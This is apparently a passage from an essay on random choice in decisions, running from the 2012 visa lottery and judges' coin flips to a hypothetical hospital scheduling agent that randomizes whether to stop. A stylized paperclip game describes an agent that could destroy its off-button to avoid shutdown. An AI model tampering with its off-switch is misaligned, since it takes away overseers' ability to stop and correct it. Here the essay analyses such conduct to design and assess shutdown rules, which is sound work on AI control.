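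When a lottery decides among equal claims, its fairness depends on the procedure. The United States offers 50,000 "diversity visas" a year to people from countries that send it few immigrants, and the law requires it to allocate them in random order. For 2012, people submitted nearly 15 million petitions for 100,000 places on the list of those who could apply for a visa. According to *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, a new program took the petitions in the order a database had stored them instead of shuffling them, so 98% of the winners had submitted their petitions on the first two days of a 30-day period.

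About 22,000 winners had seen their results before the government took them offline. The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) declared the results void because they were not "a fair, random selection of entrants". Some of the winners sued, but a court ruled that the department had acted reasonably. Most of the original winners didn't win the second draw.

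The winners had done nothing wrong, and a fair draw could have picked any one of them. The error showed only in the results as a whole. But when entrants have equal claims, a winner is entitled to the prize only because a fair draw picked them. This draw was not fair, so the winners had no argument for keeping their places.

The faulty rule broke the State Department's promise that applicants would have an equal chance whatever day they applied. The rule was arguably harmless otherwise, since the date of an application has no bearing on how much someone deserves a visa. Samaha raises a similar point about the 1969 military draft lottery, which drew birthdays from a badly mixed container. A draw that picked only men born in December might have been morally acceptable, because a birthday is no reason to send someone to war or to spare him. Like the State Department, a developer who declares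 an agent's odds makes a promise, and breaks it if the agent follows some other rule, even a harmless one.

The government could also repeat the visa draw before anyone had received a visa, but a hospital that discovers its agent's coin was unfair can't undo the delays to operations it has already postponed.

### Judges who flip coins

Judges in the United States risk their careers if they decide a case by coin toss. A New York judge tossed a coin to decide whether a defendant would spend 20 or 30 days in jail, and the state's commission on judicial conduct barred the judge from office. Louisiana's supreme court sanctioned a judge for appearing to decide guilt by a coin flip, whatever the real basis for the decision.

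The most sympathetic case Samaha describes involves Helen Brown, a family court judge in Michigan. A father and his children's grandparents couldn't agree on who would have the children on Christmas Eve and who on Christmas Day. Brown urged them to settle it themselves. When they failed, and she found their arguments equally compelling, she settled it with a coin flip. The state's high court censured her in 2003, though she also faced a separate misconduct charge. Samaha considers her use of a coin perfectly rational.

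Disciplinary bodies mostly argue that the public expects reasoned rulings and will lose respect for courts that decide cases by chance. A stronger objection is that the burden of proof requires a plaintiff with weak evidence to lose, but a coin flip gives that plaintiff an even chance. This objection doesn't apply to a real tie such as Brown's.

Samaha doubts that the ideal number of judges' coin flips across millions of cases is zero. Judges who can't admit to a tie may convince themselves they are certain, decide by prejudice, or invent a tiebreaker worse than a coin flip. He still thinks a complete ban might be the best rule for fallible judges who depend on public trust.

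The same courts assign cases to judges by lot. Judges differ in skill and ideology, so some outcomes depend on the draw. Samaha defends the practice, partly because it gives every litigant a fair chance at a good judge. The parties can also try to persuade whichever judge they draw, who has to decide for reasons. If a coin decided the case, Samaha notes, they could only dispute the decision to use it.

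Patients expect reasons from a hospital, much as litigants do from a court. Brown's case suggests they may object to a coin flip even when both results are acceptable.

### Random choice in automated decisions

Computer scientists have tried to make random decisions easier to challenge. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues (2017) accept that many programs need randomness, for example to stop tax cheats from predicting audits, share scarce goods fairly, or help a robot vacuum escape from corners. But randomness also makes it easy to lose accountability. If a decision depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, nobody can show that a decision based on tails was improper, because tails was always possible.

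They therefore want the people in charge to show why the process needed randomness and that their use of it serves that purpose. The decision rule should be fixed before anyone knows whom it will affect. No one with a stake in the result should be able to influence the random input, and other people should be able to reproduce the decision.

The scheduling agent could meet the technical requirements with a committed seed or a public source of randomness. Explaining why it needs a coin is harder, because its designers aren't trying to surprise anyone or share anything out. If the agent follows Taylor and Olah's rule, they can say that its objective requires a coin but gives it no reason to tamper with its off-switch. That is a real reason, but the hospital can ask why they didn't choose one of the deterministic designs and accept its drawbacks. If they trained the agent with DReST, they needed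 random choice mainly in training, so they would have to explain why it still flips a coin once deployed.

The main limitation of this approach is that a bad rule can pass every check. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving a program matches its specification doesn't show that the specification is lawful or good policy. A fair coin can also spread harm unevenly. If the agent always schedules one clinic's patients last, they bear most of the harm whenever it stops partway.

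In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) go further and recommend adding randomness to some automated decisions. They worry about hiring and lending systems that many companies share, because one flaw can shut the same person out everywhere. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One program picks nine of them but misses Juan, and an equally accurate one misses Alice. They propose randomly choosing a program for each decision from those that perform about equally well.

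If ten employers all use the program that misses Juan, all ten reject him. If each employer instead picks one of the two programs by its own coin toss, the chance that all ten reject him falls to 1 in 1,024. Alice is worse off, since she used to make every shortlist and now makes about half. If all the employers use the same coin toss, either Juan or Alice is still rejected by all ten.

Someone turned down by lot may feel that a refusal of something important should at least have a reason. Creel and Hellman answer that an employer can have a good reason for holding a lottery, such as fairness. They also argue that employers and lenders have no general duty to applicants to choose efficiently. They make exceptions for criminal justice and for cases where people have relied on announced criteria.

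This answer is reasonable for a single employer, but they don't discuss a drawback of choosing randomly among programs. They note that explanations help people correct false data or improve their chances next time. However, an applicant who fixes the problem one program identified may face a different program on the next attempt.

Creel and Hellman's argument also gives little support to the scheduling agent. A hospital has a duty of care to its patients, who rely on it. They propose randomizing only among programs that are about equally good, and each program still has its own basis for selecting a candidate. Finishing a schedule and abandoning it are rarely about equally good.

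### Whether every possible act must be defensible

Many of these problems would disappear if the agent were allowed to randomize only among acts that its overseers could defend on that occasion without mentioning the coin. Stopping the scheduling job would meet this strict condition when a clerk is on duty, but not when there is no clerk and an urgent patient is waiting.

One argument for the condition is that the patient experiences a single act, not a distribution of acts. An overseer who can't defend that act can only cite the odds, and in the example from Kroll and colleagues, the odds could excuse any act that was possible. The condition also limits the damage from a rigged draw, because whoever rigs it can choose only among acceptable acts.

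An overcrowded lifeboat seems to be a counterexample. If it will sink unless somebody leaves, the passengers may justly draw lots, but throwing a particular person overboard would be hard to defend without citing the draw. A military draft is similar. But in both cases somebody has to bear the burden and nobody has a weaker claim than anyone else to be spared, whereas nothing comparable forces a hospital to leave its schedule unfinished.

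Meeting the condition also isn't enough to make a coin flip acceptable. The New York judge could presumably have defended either 20 or 30 days in jail, but still lost the right to hold office for choosing between them by coin flip.

Another difficulty is specific to Taylor and Olah's rule. Removing one act can change how the agent chooses among the rest. Suppose the overseers in the four-action paperclip game decide that an unrequested shutdown is indefensible and make it impossible. The agent can still press the button itself and shut down, make ten paperclips, or destroy the button and make nine.

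If the agent always presses the button, a press is certain, so pressing scores 5 and the other two actions score 0. Always pressing is therefore a solution, and it is the only one. If the agent always makes paperclips, people always press the button, and the agent would score higher by pressing it itself. If the agent sometimes destroys the button, a press is less than certain, and making ten paperclips scores higher than destroying the button. The overseers have removed the randomness, but the agent now shuts itself down in every episode instead of half of them.

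If they also prevent the agent from pressing the button, its only solution is to always make ten paperclips, and people have to interrupt it every time. Overseers who apply the condition to this kind of agent therefore need to recalculate its policy after each change. The condition is still a sensible minimum requirement, because the hospital shouldn't use an agent that has no workable policy under any acceptable set of acts.

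### Designer, operator and agent

Establishing who had caused the visa lottery to fail took an investigation. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), managers in the department's consular technology office replaced a commercial program that had worked for years with one they asked a contractor to write. The tests checked that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct, but not that the selection was random. Senior staff in the Visa Office learned of the change only after the draw had failed. The technology managers said they weren't sure which office was responsible for administering the visa program, and the inspectors recommended putting a single directorate in charge.

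Random choice makes it easier to avoid responsibility, because nobody picks the particular result. Samaha notes that lifeboat passengers might feel like murderers if they voted on whom to throw overboard, but not if they drew lots. That may help people act in an emergency, but a designer could use the same excuse to avoid answering for a bad policy. As Samaha says, people remain responsible for deciding to randomize.

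The scheduling agent's designer should answer for the choice to use a coin, the acts the coin can select and the odds. The hospital, as operator, should answer for using the agent where a stop can hurt someone, and for having staff ready to take over. The agent made no judgment when it drew "stop", so it can't be blamed for the draw itself. If the agent departs from its policy, people can retrain or replace it, but it can't compensate a patient, so a person or company still has to answer for the harm.

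| What happened | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The coin said "stop", and a clerk took over as planned | Nobody did wrong, but the designer and hospital should explain the policy |
| The coin said "stop", and the hospital had ignored a warning to keep a clerk on duty | The hospital |
| The designer never told the hospital that the agent might stop | The designer |
| The coin said "work", but the agent stopped | The designer, unless the hospital had altered the agent |
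| Someone chose a seed that would make the agent stop | The person who chose it, and whoever gave them the opportunity |

A designer who sells the agent to a hospital, knowing that the hospital has no night staff, shares responsibility with the hospital for what follows, even if the manual states the odds. The two should agree in advance on who handles complaints, so that a patient doesn't have to work out who was at fault for the stop.

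### What current rules would allow

The European Union's AI Act places its main technical duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that triage emergency patients, but a tool that only schedules routine operations might fall outside the category. High-risk systems must record events automatically, allow people to interrupt them, and consistently achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. Under the original Act, these duties would start to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as emergency triage, until December 2, 2027, at the latest. Which date applies to a hospital depends on whether that change became law, and in what form.

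A declared mixture could satisfy the logging duty if the log includes the odds, the draw and the resulting action. It could also count as consistent, since the Act requires steady accuracy and robustness, not identical outputs. Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. It would be hard to show that an agent that leaves the schedule unfinished on half of all nights performs well enough for a hospital, unless its stated purpose is to share the work with staff.

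Company rules may be stricter about shutdown. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code as a guide for model development from 2027, and BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links it to growing industry concern about keeping control of future AI.

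An agent could comply with the shutdown rule if it randomizes only before anyone presses the button and always stops afterward. Obeying only 99% of genuine requests would break the rule, even if the developer had declared the other 1%. It is less clear whether the agent may stop at random without a request. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, so an unfinished schedule is a smaller failure than resisting shutdown. But if the hospital has told the agent to finish, a random stop also disobeys the hospital. To avoid that conflict, the hospital would have to know the odds and accept them before the agent starts work.
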